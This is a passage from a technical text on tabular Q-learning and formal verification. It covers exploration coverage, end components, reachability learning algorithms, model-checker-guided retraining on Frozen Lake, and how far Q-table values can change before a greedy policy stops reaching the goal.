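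Poor coverage can do much more damage if episodes can end before the agent reaches the goal. Jueng repeated the pit experiment with a reward of 5 for entering a pit. This made the route to the pit worth about 4.0, well below the 6.38 for the goal, but all ten agents learned to walk into a pit. Every training episode had ended in one, so the agents never received the goal reward.

A model checker gives the same result for a pit reward of 5 as for one of 20, because the agent misses the goal in both cases. Jueng found the cause of each failure by computing the optimal policy for each set of rewards. The optimal policy reaches the goal with a reward of 5, so that failure was caused by the training, but it goes to the pit with a reward of 20, so that one was caused by the rewards. Jueng had initially misread the failure with a reward of 5 as an agent exploiting a badly chosen reward.

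Georgiev and colleagues measured how coverage depends on the exploration rate ε. They trained agents on a deterministic grid with obstacles, using a fixed penalty per step and a learning rate of 1. They did 100 training runs per setting, each with up to 1,000 episodes.

| ε | Runs in which every state's value became optimal | Mean time until the start's value was optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.17 s |
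| 0.25 | 0% | 0.20 s |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.25 s |
| 0.75 | 76% | 0.35 s |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.49 s |
| 1 | 100% | 1.28 s |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the values of all states are optimal. An agent with some wrong values may still reach the goal from every state, so the percentages are not success rates for reaching the goal. With little exploration, the agent finds the best route from the usual start sooner, but then keeps following it and learns little about the rest of the grid.

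An agent that always starts in the same place can still end up in badly learned rows if its moves sometimes go wrong. When Georgiev and colleagues made each move succeed with probability 0.999, the agents trained with ε = 0 took between 64 and 27,731 steps to reach the goal, with the longest run more than nine times the 3,000-step training limit. With ε = 0.25, the longest run was 66 steps, the same as for the exact solution. A rare slip probably took the ε = 0 agents off their usual route and into badly learned rows.

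Good coverage isn't always enough either. When moves succeeded with probability 0.99, the values did not become optimal across the whole grid, even with fully random exploration and up to 10,000 episodes. With a learning rate of 0.99, each update almost overwrites the old estimate, so an entry mostly reflects the latest outcome instead of an average. After training at this rate, the longest run took 610 steps, compared with 70 with a rate of 0.5.

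### End components

One way to avoid the problems with discounting is to run Q-learning with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 at the goal, so that it learns the probability of reaching the goal. But this can fail in any environment where the agent can postpone the end of an episode indefinitely.

An agent can keep moving forever within an end component, which is a set of state-action pairs with two properties. First, every possible outcome of an action in the set leads to a state that also has an action in the set. Second, the agent can get from any of these states to any other using only actions in the set. The largest end component in the corridor contains every action except moving right in s2, since an agent that avoids that move can wander through the corridor forever.

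End components break naive learning because the values inside them can justify themselves. Suppose that an agent can either stay where it is or leave, and that leaving takes it to the goal with probability 0.5 and into a hole otherwise. The value V of this state must satisfy

V = max(V, 0.5)

The state's correct value is 0.5, but every number from 0.5 to 1 solves the equation. If the designer starts the table at 1 to encourage exploration, the entry for leaving falls to about 0.5 with experience, but the entry for staying remains at 1 after every update, so the greedy agent stays forever. Searching for states that cannot reach the goal fixed a similar problem for Markov chains, but it doesn't help here because this state can reach the goal.

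An agent that enters an end component with no exit never finishes the episode, so it also stops learning about the rest of the environment.

The usual remedy is to merge each maximal end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can leave it. In the example, the only remaining action is to leave, which has a value of 0.5. The corridor shrinks to one state with one useful action, moving right in s2. This gives the correct value of 1 but doesn't show how an agent in s0 can get to s2. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* solves this by treating the state with the best exit as a temporary target and finding how to reach it from the rest of the component. This also prevents the endless loops that ties can cause.

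### Learning the probability of arrival

The staged algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* builds a model from samples and refines it. In stage k, it works as follows.

1. Assume that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and set both the error tolerance and the permitted chance of failure to 1/2ᵏ.
2. Simulate many episodes and count the outcomes of each action.
3. Merge the end components in the resulting model.
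4. Compute lower and upper bounds on the values, and extract a policy.

The assumption in step 1 is a guess, but it becomes true after enough halvings. The paper proves that, from then on, enough simulations make the policy optimal to within the tolerance, except with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. An MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the best success probability exceeds the next best by some positive amount. Once the tolerance falls below this amount, any policy that is optimal to within the tolerance must be optimal. The permitted failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards.

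The theorem requires a finite MDP, known states and actions, and a simulator that the learner can restart, but it allows end components. However, the critical stage can be extremely late. The paper derives a lower bound on any nonzero difference between the values of two policies. For four states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of one tenth, this bound is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, and the tolerance doesn't fall below it until stage 78.

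In practice, good policies appeared much sooner. In ten runs of an implementation with practical adjustments on each of nine benchmarks, the success probability of the learned policy settled at a median of stage 2. The bounds took much longer to converge, and for the dining philosophers they began to do so only around stage 16.

Chang and Bansal's Quasar is Q-learning without the discount factor γ, with values fixed at 1 at the goal and 0 at other terminal states. The usual convergence proof doesn't apply, because it relies on γ to shrink the largest error with each round of updates. Chang and Bansal instead use T, the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode over all starting states and policies. They divide each state's error by the longest expected time to the end from that state under any policy. A round of exact updates then multiplies the largest scaled error by at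 most 1 − 1/T, which is 0.9 when T is 10. When the agent can stay in an end component forever, T is infinite and the argument fails.

Their main theorem is that every entry converges to the true reachability value with probability 1, under two assumptions. No end component may contain a non-terminal state, and the learning rates for each state-action pair must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies the second assumption. The greedy policy is therefore exactly optimal from some point onwards, however the code breaks ties. The exploring policy that the agent follows during training has no such guarantee.

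The order of the updates greatly affects how quickly the entries converge. With a rate of 1/n, each entry is the average of all its targets so far, including the early zeros. If an agent in the corridor walks straight to the goal every episode, the entry for right in s0 is 0 after the first episode, 0.62 after ten and 0.94 after a hundred. Quasar's second version stores each episode and applies the updates backwards from the end, which sets all three entries for right to 1 after one episode.

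The table gives the median errors in the value of the initial state after up to 36 hours.

| Benchmark | Best probability | Steps to goal | Online updates | Backward updates | Staged algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewire | 1 | 76 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Consensus | 1 | 12 | 0.79 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.039 |
| Pacman | 0.551 | 7 | 0.00016 | 0.00001 | 0.062 |
| CSMA | 0.5 | 47 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.041 |
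| Zeroconf | 0.00002 | 17 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.065 |

Some of the backward version's excellent results are weak evidence that it finds good policies. On six of the nine benchmarks, the best probability of reaching the goal is 1, and Chang and Bansal explain the very fast convergence there with a theorem for environments in which every terminal state is a target. If that condition holds and the agent can't avoid termination, every policy reaches the goal with probability 1, so the agent can't choose wrongly. The dining philosophers benchmark is one of these six, which may also explain why the staged algorithm found a good policy for it so early.

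The Zeroconf result is even less informative, because the error equals the best probability itself, as it would if the estimate had stayed at its initial value of 0. Only Pacman and CSMA are real tests, and the backward version does well on both, although Chang and Bansal had to merge the end components first.

### What remains open after finite training

A guarantee of convergence in the limit means that training will eventually produce an optimal policy, but not that any particular table is good enough. On Firewire, the online version's estimate of the probability of success was still 0 after 280 million samples, even though every episode had reached the goal. The convergence theorem applies to this run, but 36 hours weren't enough for the estimate to converge.

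Deciding when to stop training is also difficult. Chang and Bansal's pseudocode stops when the largest change to the table during an episode falls below a threshold. In their two-action example, one action reaches the target with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 3/4. If the first episode ends in the non-target terminal state, every entry in the table is still 0, so training stops and the tie-breaking rule chooses the action. The experiments avoid this problem by comparing the table with exact values computed beforehand, which someone learning in an unknown environment doesn't have.

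No stopping rule can solve this in general. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a hole, while another reaches the goal with probability p, which is tiny or 0, and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Repeating the second action is certain to reach the goal eventually if p is positive, but if p is 0 it never will, and the first action is better. If p is one in a million, 1,000 attempts will all fail about 99.9% of the time, so the results will usually look the same as if p were 0.

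A known lower limit on nonzero values of p makes the problem solvable. If p is either 0 or at least 0.01, then 299 failures in a row are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it is 0. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* uses this calculation to detect end components, but replaces the unknown limit with the current stage's guess, so its conclusions at any finite stage are only as reliable as that guess. A model checker that has the true transition probabilities doesn't need to guess. For the policy that repeats the second action, it returns 1 if p is one in a million and 0 if p is 0.

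## Using failed checks to improve training

When a table fails a check, the designer can train it for longer. A more specific remedy is to train the agent on the run that the model checker returns. Raviv, Kugler and colleagues developed this idea in three papers. They adapted imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour, by using a model checker as the expert.

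In *Learning Through Imitation by Using Formal Verification*, Raviv, Bronshtein and colleagues (2023) tried the method on several common problems that classical methods had already solved. They claim that it improves learning and can prove convergence. The convergence claim holds only in a narrow sense, because a passed check proves that the greedy policy reaches the goal but not that the Q-values are correct or that the route is the shortest. In a deterministic environment with a reward only at the goal, a designer can prove that the route is optimal by finding the length of the shortest route and checking that the agent arrives in that many steps.

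### The verify-and-retrain loop

The first paper dealt with deterministic agents. *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, a workshop paper from later in 2023, extends the method to random behaviour:

1. Train the agent with ordinary Q-learning for a set number of epochs.
2. Use PRISM to compute the probability that the agent reaches the goal, and stop if it exceeds a chosen threshold.
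3. Take the greedy action in every state and build the transition system ⟨V, θ, ρ⟩ from these actions.
4. Use a non-probabilistic model checker to test whether this system reaches the goal from every permitted start.
5. If it doesn't, give the agent a trajectory from the model checker as a demonstration.
6. Return to step 1, unless the number of epochs has reached its limit.

PRISM measures how good the policy is, while the non-probabilistic checker supplies a single run to use as the demonstration.

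### A failure or a path to the goal

The trajectory in step 5 could be either of two very different things. If the designer asks whether the greedy policy reaches the goal, the counterexample is a failure, such as s0 → s0 → … for the faulty corridor table. To get a success instead, the designer removes the policy from the model, makes every action available, and asks the checker to prove that the agent never reaches the goal. In SMV, the main lines for the corridor are:

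```
  init(pos) := s0;
  next(pos) := case
      pos = s0 : {s0, s1};
      pos = s1 : {s0, s2};
      pos = s2 : {s1, goal};
      TRUE     : goal;
    esac;
LTLSPEC G (pos != goal)
```

The property is false, and the path s0 → s1 → s2 → goal is a counterexample. A bounded model checker that tries paths of length 1, then 2, and so on finds a shortest path. The init line should name the state where the agent got stuck. If it allows s0, s1 and s2, the checker can return the single step from s2 to the goal, which doesn't help an agent stuck in s0.

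Q-learning can replay either trajectory as if the agent had just experienced it. Suppose the table has 0.80 for left and 0.78 for right in s0, and the learning rate is 1. Replaying one step of the failure lowers the entry for left to 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the agent now moves right. Replaying a failure can therefore help when an entry is too high, but it changes nothing if the agent has never reached the goal and every entry is still 0. Replaying the path to the goal from the last step to the first sets the entries for right to 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in one pass. An agent trained on the failure by ordinary imitation learning would copy its actions and learn to walk into the wall.

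It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the agents received a trajectory that fails or one that reaches the goal. The workshop paper describes a counterexample "violating the desired specification", which suggests a failure, but also calls it an expert trajectory. In their 2022 talk, Raviv and colleagues described NuSMV as an expert that "gives the agent the solution", which suggests a path to the goal. The workshop paper also doesn't explain how the agent learns from the trajectory.

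For Frozen Lake, a path to the goal is the more likely reading because the standard version gives a reward only at the goal. If the table starts at zero, an agent that never reaches the goal has only zeros in its table, and replaying a failure leaves them unchanged.

A designer can also use both kinds. An earlier project at the software company Galois generated expert trajectories with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations, and used counterexamples to direct the search. For a table, the failed check would show where the agent gets stuck, and a second query would find a path from there to the goal.

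### Results on Frozen Lake

The workshop paper reports results on 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids, with a "stochastic rate" between 0 and 0.3. Agents trained with the loop succeeded most often when this rate was low. Plain Q-learning did so badly that the team left it off the graph. The paper describes the work as in its initial stages.

The success rates are less impressive than the comparison suggests. The paper calls them high at the lower rates of randomness, but the graph's scale ends at 0.5, so they appear to be no more than about one half. They are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain how it averages them or whether the randomness comes from slips on the ice or random choices by the agent. Without any randomness, a greedy policy reaches the goal from a given start either always or never, so a success rate of one half would have to be an average over starts or training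 runs.

Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues extend the method to neural networks in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* (2026, presented at a 2025 conference). They tested it on Frozen Lake and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and report substantially higher success rates and up to 70% fewer training episodes. The 70% is the largest reduction, and episode counts don't include the time the verifier needs.

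### Was the baseline fair?

Near-zero success on a grid of 100 cells may be due more to how the team set up Q-learning than to the algorithm. Researchers had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge could need exponential time to find a goal, even in a deterministic environment. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a simple change makes the problem tractable, either penalising every action or starting the Q-table at different values.

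On Frozen Lake, a penalty per step would also require a penalty for falling, as in the earlier choice between a risky step and a certain route. Starting every Q-table entry at 1 requires neither. Without slipping and with a learning rate of 1, the value of an action that leads into a hole drops to 0 after one try, and the value of any other action that doesn't reach the goal drops to at most γ, so the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried.

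Even the tie-breaking rule could explain a near-zero baseline. Suppose the table starts at zero, ties go to left and ε is 0.1. Until the agent first finds the goal, it chooses left with probability 0.925 and right with probability 0.025 at each step. On ice without slipping, this agent almost never crosses ten columns.

We can't tell whether any of this happened, because the workshop paper mentions several hyperparameter configurations without listing them. Pierré's tutorial *Frozenlake benchmark*, which runs plain Q-learning on maps of different sizes, gives its settings in full. They include 2,000 episodes, a learning rate of 0.8, a discount factor of 0.95, an exploration rate of 0.1 and 20 training runs, with slipping turned off.

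### What a planner could do with the same model

A better-tuned baseline would still be at a disadvantage, because the model checker is given the map and the rules of movement, while plain Q-learning has to discover them. Anyone with that information can solve the task without learning. A 20 × 20 grid has 400 cells and at most 1,600 cell-action pairs. Without slipping, one backward search from the goal finds a shortest route from every cell that can reach it. With slipping, a Pmax query would have shown how much the learned policies could improve.

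For problems of this size, the loop therefore illustrates the idea but is not a practical way to find a policy. It could be useful when the model is only an approximation, because the demonstration would give the agent a rough route and Q-learning in the real environment would correct it. It could also help when a model is too large to compute exact probabilities for, but a search can still find one path to the goal.

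Another reason to train on an expert's solution is to get a faster agent. In *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, Chakraborty, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to imitate a policy that is slow to compute. They use statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from sampled runs, to detect when the network needs more training data. They then collect that data in situations where the network and the slow policy disagree. They test this on Frozen Lake and Pac-Man. A tabular agent gains little from this approach, because one can store the slow policy's actions in a table and look them up just as quickly.

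### Checking a slippery lake as if it were dry

Step 4 of the loop has another problem on slippery ice. The workshop paper doesn't specify how the non-probabilistic model treats slips. If the model includes every possible slip, AF goal will usually fail, as it did for the damaged corridor, with or without the hole. If the model ignores slips, it doesn't match the slippery lake, so the check can pass a policy that doesn't reliably reach the goal or fail one that does.

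The standard 4 × 4 map from Gym's *Frozen Lake* documentation shows this. S is the start, F is frozen ice, H is a hole and G is the goal:

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

In the slippery version, the agent moves in the intended direction or to either side of it, with probability 1/3 for each of the three directions. Moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

If the agent never slips, one shortest route is down, down, right, down, right, right. After the first move, a hole is to the agent's right. On slippery ice, the best action in that cell is to move left into the wall, because the agent can then slip only up or down. If the model ignores slips, this action keeps the agent in the same cell forever, so the best policy for slippery ice fails the check.

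The next table compares the best policy at each slip rate with a policy that follows the route above and takes a shortest route from every other cell. The slip rate is the total probability of going sideways, so the standard version has a rate of 2/3. We can calculate the probabilities by solving one equation per cell, as with the damaged corridor.

| Policy | Check that ignores slips | Success at slip rate 0.3 | Success at slip rate 2/3 |
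|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | passes | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Best for that slip rate | fails | 0.99 | 0.82 |

If step 4 ignores slips, the loop can demonstrate a much riskier route even after training has found the best policy. At a slip rate of 2/3, no policy can reach a threshold of 0.9 in step 2, so this is certain to happen if training finds the best policy before the epoch limit. The designer should therefore use Pmax before training to choose an achievable threshold. It also makes sense to keep a copy of the table with the highest PRISM result so far, in case a demonstration makes the policy worse.

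Another option is to remove dangerous actions instead of demonstrating good ones. De Sanctis used SPIN to find every action that could lead directly into a hole, including through a slip, and removed these actions before training. About 30% to 60% of the actions remained. The agents learned faster and never fell into a hole. But on the slippery 4 × 4 map, the third cell in the second row has holes on both sides, so all four actions there are dangerous, and an agent that slips into this cell has no permitted action.

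### When to stop training

In the 2022 talk, Raviv and colleagues described two simpler uses of NuSMV. Before training, they used it to check whether the problem had a solution. During training, they used it to decide whether the agent had learned enough to reach the goal.

The second check helps with a common difficulty in Q-learning, which is deciding when to stop training. The team's program stopped when changes to the table fell below a bound, but the right bound isn't obvious in advance. A small bound can waste time on values that no longer affect the agent's choices, while a large one can stop training too soon. The team could use NuSMV to test whether a larger bound was good enough.

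In the corridor, stopping once the check passes could shorten training. Suppose the table starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, ties go to left, and the agent walks straight from s0 to the goal in every training episode. After three episodes, the entries for right in s0, s1 and s2 are about 0.10, 0.45 and 0.88, while the entries for left are still 0, so the greedy policy passes the check. The largest change per episode doesn't fall below 0.001 until episode 17, so a program that uses this threshold to stop would run 14 more episodes without changing any greedy action.

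The check must match what the designer wants. If the agent only has to reach the goal, AF goal is enough in a deterministic environment. If the agent must take a shortest route, the check also needs a step limit. In a random environment, the designer can stop training when the probability PRISM computes is close enough to Pmax.

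## How far values can change before the goal is lost

A passed check applies to one frozen table, but the agent may use slightly different values. Training may have continued for a few more episodes, for example, or a small device may store the numbers less precisely. The reachability radius is the largest bound for which the greedy policy still reaches the goal after any smaller change to the table's entries.

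### When a change can alter an action

Suppose each entry in the table can rise or fall by at most e. The action gap is the difference between the highest value in a state's row and the value of another action in that row. At worst, the highest value falls by e and the other rises by e, so the gap narrows by 2e. An action can therefore become greedy if and only if its gap is at most 2e. If the gap is exactly 2e, the two actions can tie, and the tie-breaking rule decides between them. The other actions in the row don't affect this result, because their values can also fall by e.

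In the corridor's optimal table, the gaps are 0.081 in s0, 0.171 in s1 and 0.19 in s2. Changes of 0.04 can bring the values in s0 to 0.77 for right and 0.769 for left, so the agent still moves right. Changes of 0.041 can bring them to 0.769 for right and 0.77 for left, and the agent then walks into the wall forever. The radius is half the smallest gap, or 0.0405. If only one entry per row could change, it would have to change by the full 0.081 to close that gap.

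The radius is a property of the stored table, and an accurate table can be less robust than an inaccurate one. The corridor table with 0.3 for right and 0.2 for left in every row is wrong in every entry and has a radius of 0.05. After the agent walks straight to the goal three times at a learning rate of 1, the entries for right are exact, those for left are still 0, and the radius is 0.405. When the agent later explores moving left, those entries rise to their correct values and the radius shrinks to 0.0405.

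### How gaps shrink with distance

In a deterministic environment with a single reward of 1 at the goal, the best action d steps from the goal is worth γ^(d−1). Standing still for one step, for instance by walking into a wall, and then taking the shortest route is worth γ^d. The gap between the two is

γ^(d−1) − γ^d = γ^(d−1) × (1 − γ)

For s0, where d is 3, this gives 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081. The next table shows the gap at greater distances.

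| Steps to the goal | Gap at γ = 0.9 | Gap at γ = 0.99 | Largest gap for any γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.0098 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 0.0074 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 |

A low discount factor makes the gaps wide near the goal and tiny far away, while a high one makes them narrow everywhere. The gap at distance d is largest when γ is 1 − 1/d, where it is about 0.37/d for long routes. If an agent can stand still 50 steps from the goal, its exact table therefore has a radius of at most 0.0037, whatever the discount factor. Multiplying the reward by 100 also multiplies the radius by 100, so a value of e is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the reward.

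Narrow gaps between action values do not by themselves make a table hard to learn. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) trained agents on a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end, and counted a policy as successful only if it moved towards the better exit in every state. Tables did well at every discount factor, but coarser representations, in which neighbouring states share parameters, failed when the discount factor was too low. Making all rewards 100 times larger widened every gap by the same factor but did not noticeably help.

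Van Seijen and colleagues propose that the coarser representations failed because the gaps differ so much in size from state to state. This variation also matters when an error of fixed size affects every entry. At γ = 0.9, the gap in value between moving toward the goal and standing still is 175 times wider next to the goal than 50 steps away, so an error that is harmless near the goal can prevent the policy from reaching it from farther away.

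Their remedy is to learn roughly the logarithm of each value. Standing still multiplies a value by γ, which lowers its logarithm by −ln γ, or 0.105 at γ = 0.9, regardless of the distance to the goal. The method adds a small constant before taking the logarithm, so this holds only up to a distance that the designer chooses. In a corridor with 50 positions before the goal, using logarithms raises the radius from about 0.03% of the range of stored values to about 1%.

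### Why the smallest gap can mislead

In the corridor, every wrong action leads to a loop, so the radius is half the smallest gap. Other environments have several good routes. In an open 3 × 3 grid with the start in one corner, the goal in the opposite corner and γ = 0.9, moving right and moving down from the start are both worth 0.729, so the gap between them is 0. Three other cells have the same kind of tie. Half the smallest gap is therefore 0, but a slight change in the values would not keep the agent from the goal, because both tied actions lead one step closer to it. The agent arrives in four steps whichever it picks.

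The first harmful action is walking into the wall at the start, which is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561. Its gap to the best action is 0.0729, so the radius is half that, 0.03645. In every other cell, the gap to standing still or moving away from the goal is wider.

Checking each alternative action separately would not work either, because changes that are harmless alone can together keep the agent from reaching the goal. Suppose rooms A and B each have one door to the goal and one door to the other room, and the table has a value of 1 for the goal doors and 0.9 for the doors between the rooms. If the greedy action changes in only one room, the agent goes from that room to the other and then to the goal. If it changes in both, the agent walks back and forth forever. A correct test therefore has to consider every combination of changes.

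### An exact test

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states, but a model checker doesn't have to try them one by one. To test a given e:

1. In each state, keep every action whose value is within 2e of the row's maximum.
2. Remove all other actions from the MDP.
3. Compute the minimum probability of reaching the goal in the smaller MDP, using the query Pmin=? [F goal].
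4. Pass the table if this probability meets the required threshold from every start.

When e is 0, this check is the same as the greedy policy check in *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, except that it covers every way of breaking ties.

The minimum in step 3 covers every table within e of the stored one, since the greedy policy of such a table uses only actions that step 1 kept. It is also not too pessimistic, because for any choice of one kept action per state, some table within e gives every chosen action the highest value in its row, possibly tied. Raising each chosen entry by e and lowering the rest of its row by e produces such a table, since each row can change independently.

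A corrupted table always picks the same action in the same state, whereas the model checker's minimum also ranges over policies that remember the past or act at random. These additional policies can't do more damage than the worst corrupted table, for the following reason.

Let x(s) be the lowest probability of reaching the goal from state s under any policy, including policies that use memory or randomness. In each state s, some kept action leads to next states whose average x equals x(s). Consider the policy that always takes this action in s. Its probability of reaching the goal within 0 steps is at most x(s), because both are 1 if s is the goal and the probability is 0 otherwise. Suppose its probability of reaching the goal within n steps is at most x(s) from every state s. Its probability within n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step probabilities over the next states, so it is at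 most the average of x over those states, which is x(s). By induction, its probability of reaching the goal within any number of steps is at most x(s). The policy therefore achieves the minimum without memory or randomness.

This argument also extends the guarantee to values that fluctuate during a run. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, distinguishes static uncertainty, where an adversary must make the same choice each time a state-action pair recurs, from dynamic uncertainty, where it can choose differently each time. An adversary that changes the table at every step, while keeping it within e of the stored values, corresponds to a policy with memory. Allowing memory does not change the minimum, so the radius stays the same.

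The ideas behind this test are well known. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) studies "multi-strategies", which allow several actions in a state, and calls one sound if the required property holds whichever allowed actions the controller takes. It also notes that, for reachability, an opponent with memory can violate the property only if one without memory can. Finding the most permissive sound multi-strategy is NP-hard. Here the table and e already determine the allowed actions, so the test only has to check soundness, which is much easier.

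*Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) is even more closely related. Milani Fard and Pineau wanted to let doctors choose among nearly optimal treatments while guaranteeing a good result whichever one they picked. They compute the worst case by reversing the sign of the rewards and solving the resulting MDP as usual. Their guarantee concerns the return, not the probability of reaching a goal, and neither work considers errors in a learned table. The test above is therefore best read as a derivation from standard results, not as a published algorithm.

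### Finding the radius

Raising e can only add actions, so the minimum probability never increases. It can change only when e reaches half of some gap. The radius is therefore half of the smallest gap at which the test fails, and a binary search finds it:

1. List the gaps of all actions in all rows, remove duplicates and sort them.
2. Take the middle gap, keep every action whose gap is no larger, and compute the minimum probability.
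3. If the test fails, continue with the smaller gaps. If it passes, continue with the larger ones.
4. When one failing gap remains with none below it that fails, halve it.

The 3 × 3 grid has eight distinct gaps, from 0 to 0.19, so four checks are enough. A table with a million states and four actions has at most about three million gaps, so 22 checks are enough. If the test fails at gap 0, the table has no margin, either because its greedy policy misses the goal or because a tie broken the wrong way would make it miss.

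In a deterministic environment, the formula `AF goal` replaces the probability query, as it did for ties. In a stochastic environment, a graph search is enough to check whether the policy reaches the goal with probability 1. Lower thresholds require a method that computes both a lower and an upper bound on that probability.

Memory can be a bigger constraint than the number of checks. The smaller MDP is almost the induced Markov chain when e is small, but it approaches the full MDP as e grows and may not fit in memory. It is then better to start with the smallest gaps and work upwards. Stopping early still gives a lower bound on the radius.

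The radius depends on the start state. In the corridor, a run from s1 enters s0 only if the agent turns left in s1, which requires a change of at least 0.0855. The faulty row in s0 has no effect on the run under smaller changes, so the radius from s1 is 0.0855. From s2, it is 0.095.

The radius also depends on the required probability of success. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a risky step that succeeds with probability 0.8 and a certain route of four steps. At γ = 0.95 these are worth 0.8 and 0.857, so the agent takes the certain route, but changes of more than 0.0287 can make it take the risky step. If this is the agent's only choice and success is required with probability 1, the radius is 0.0287. If the required probability is only 0.8, no change can make the agent miss it, because both options meet it.

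### How much return an error can cost

A classic result bounds the effect of errors on the return instead of on reachability. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if every entry of a Q-table is within e of its exact value, the greedy policy loses at most

2e / (1 − γ)

of the optimal return from any state. The proof is short, and the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give it directly for Q-values. Let L be the largest loss in any state. The action that looks best is at most 2e worse than the action that is best, so the first step costs at most 2e. The agent then arrives in a state where it loses at most L, discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2e + γL, and rearranging gives the bound.

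The bound is tight in the corridor. At e = 0.0405 it equals 0.081/0.1 = 0.81, which is the entire value of s0. An error this large can set both entries in s0 to 0.7695, and if ties go to left, the agent stays there and its return is 0. Each bump into the wall loses only 0.081, but the agent repeats it at every step, and the discounted losses sum to 0.81.

The bound also gives a guarantee about reachability. In a deterministic environment with a single reward of 1 at the goal, any positive return means that the agent arrives. From a start d steps away, the optimal return is γ^(d−1), so the agent is sure to arrive if 2e/(1 − γ) is smaller than that. Solving for e gives

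e < γ^(d−1) × (1 − γ) / 2

which is half the gap to standing still. The radius of the exact table can't be smaller than this, and if the agent can stand still at the start, it can't be larger either. That is why the formula gives exactly 0.0405 for the corridor and 0.03645 for the 3 × 3 grid. From s1 and s2, where the agent can't stand still, it guarantees only 0.045 and 0.05, about half the true radii.

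In a random environment, the guarantee is only a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal. In the corridor with a hole beside s1, the optimal return from s0 is 0.691 at γ = 0.9. An error of 0.001 in the learned values lowers the return by at most 0.02, to no less than 0.671. The goal is three steps away, so a successful run has a return of at most 0.81. The agent therefore reaches the goal with probability at least 0.671/0.81 ≈ 0.83. The exact test gives 0.875, because every gap between action values is too large for this error to change the agent's choice.

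However, Singh and Yee warn that if the discount factor is small enough, a policy that never reaches the goal may have almost the same value as an optimal one. At γ = 0.9 and a distance of 50 steps, the optimal return is 0.0057, so an agent that never arrives loses only that much.

This difference between return and reachability also limits how useful action-gap theory is here. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that the wider the action gap, the more return a mistake loses but the less likely it is. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, shows that in episodes of limited length, if few states have narrow gaps, the loss from wrong actions shrinks faster than in proportion to the error in the values. Both results concern averages over states, but a single narrow gap on the agent's only route can make every run fail to reach the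 goal. A mistake that loses little return once can also trap the agent if it recurs at every visit.

### Choosing a stopping threshold

For value iteration with a known model, we can work out how small the changes in a table must be before it is safe to stop updating it. One full sweep of exact updates shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. If the largest change in a sweep is δ, the error before the sweep was therefore at most δ plus γ times itself, which gives

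error ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Singh and Yee attribute a bound of this form to Porteus (1971) and note that it is practical because one can compute δ without knowing the exact values. The table is sure to reach the goal if this error is smaller than the exact table's radius, so the program can stop once δ is below the radius times 1 − γ. For the corridor, this threshold is 0.0405 × 0.1 = 0.00405.

The radius of the exact table is usually unknown until the computation ends, but in a deterministic environment with a single reward at the goal, the formula for standing still gives a lower bound. The threshold is then γ^(d−1) × (1 − γ)² / 2, where d is the largest distance from any start to the goal. In an open 20 × 20 grid with the goal in a corner, d is 38 and the threshold at γ = 0.9 is about 0.0001. When d is 50, the threshold is about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9 and almost the same at γ = 0.99, where slower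 convergence offsets the wider gap. These thresholds are sufficient but often stricter than necessary.

The argument fails for Q-learning from samples, because a small change may only mean that the learning rate is small. With the rate of 1/n that Chang and Bansal use and values between 0 and 1, no update from the 247th visit onwards can change an entry by more than 0.00405, however wrong the entry is.

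A more reliable method is to freeze the table and measure the difference for every state-action pair without multiplying by the learning rate. In a deterministic environment, one sample per pair is enough, and the bound above applies to the result. In a random environment, each pair needs an average over many samples. Estimating one average to within 0.004 with 95% confidence takes over 100,000 samples by Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error. Anyone who has a model of the environment can check the stored table directly instead of sampling.

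### Softmax policies

As the learned values change, a greedy policy keeps choosing the same action until another action's value becomes the highest, while a softmax policy's action probabilities shift gradually. If each value changes by at most e, the odds of a softmax policy choosing one action over another change by a factor of at most exp(2e/τ), where τ is the temperature.

In the corridor with τ = 0.1, an error of 0.0405 can lower the probability of moving right in s0 from 0.69 to 0.5. The probability of reaching the goal within three steps falls from 0.51 to 0.27 if the error is as harmful as possible in every row. For the greedy agent, this probability stays at 1 for errors up to the radius and then drops to 0.

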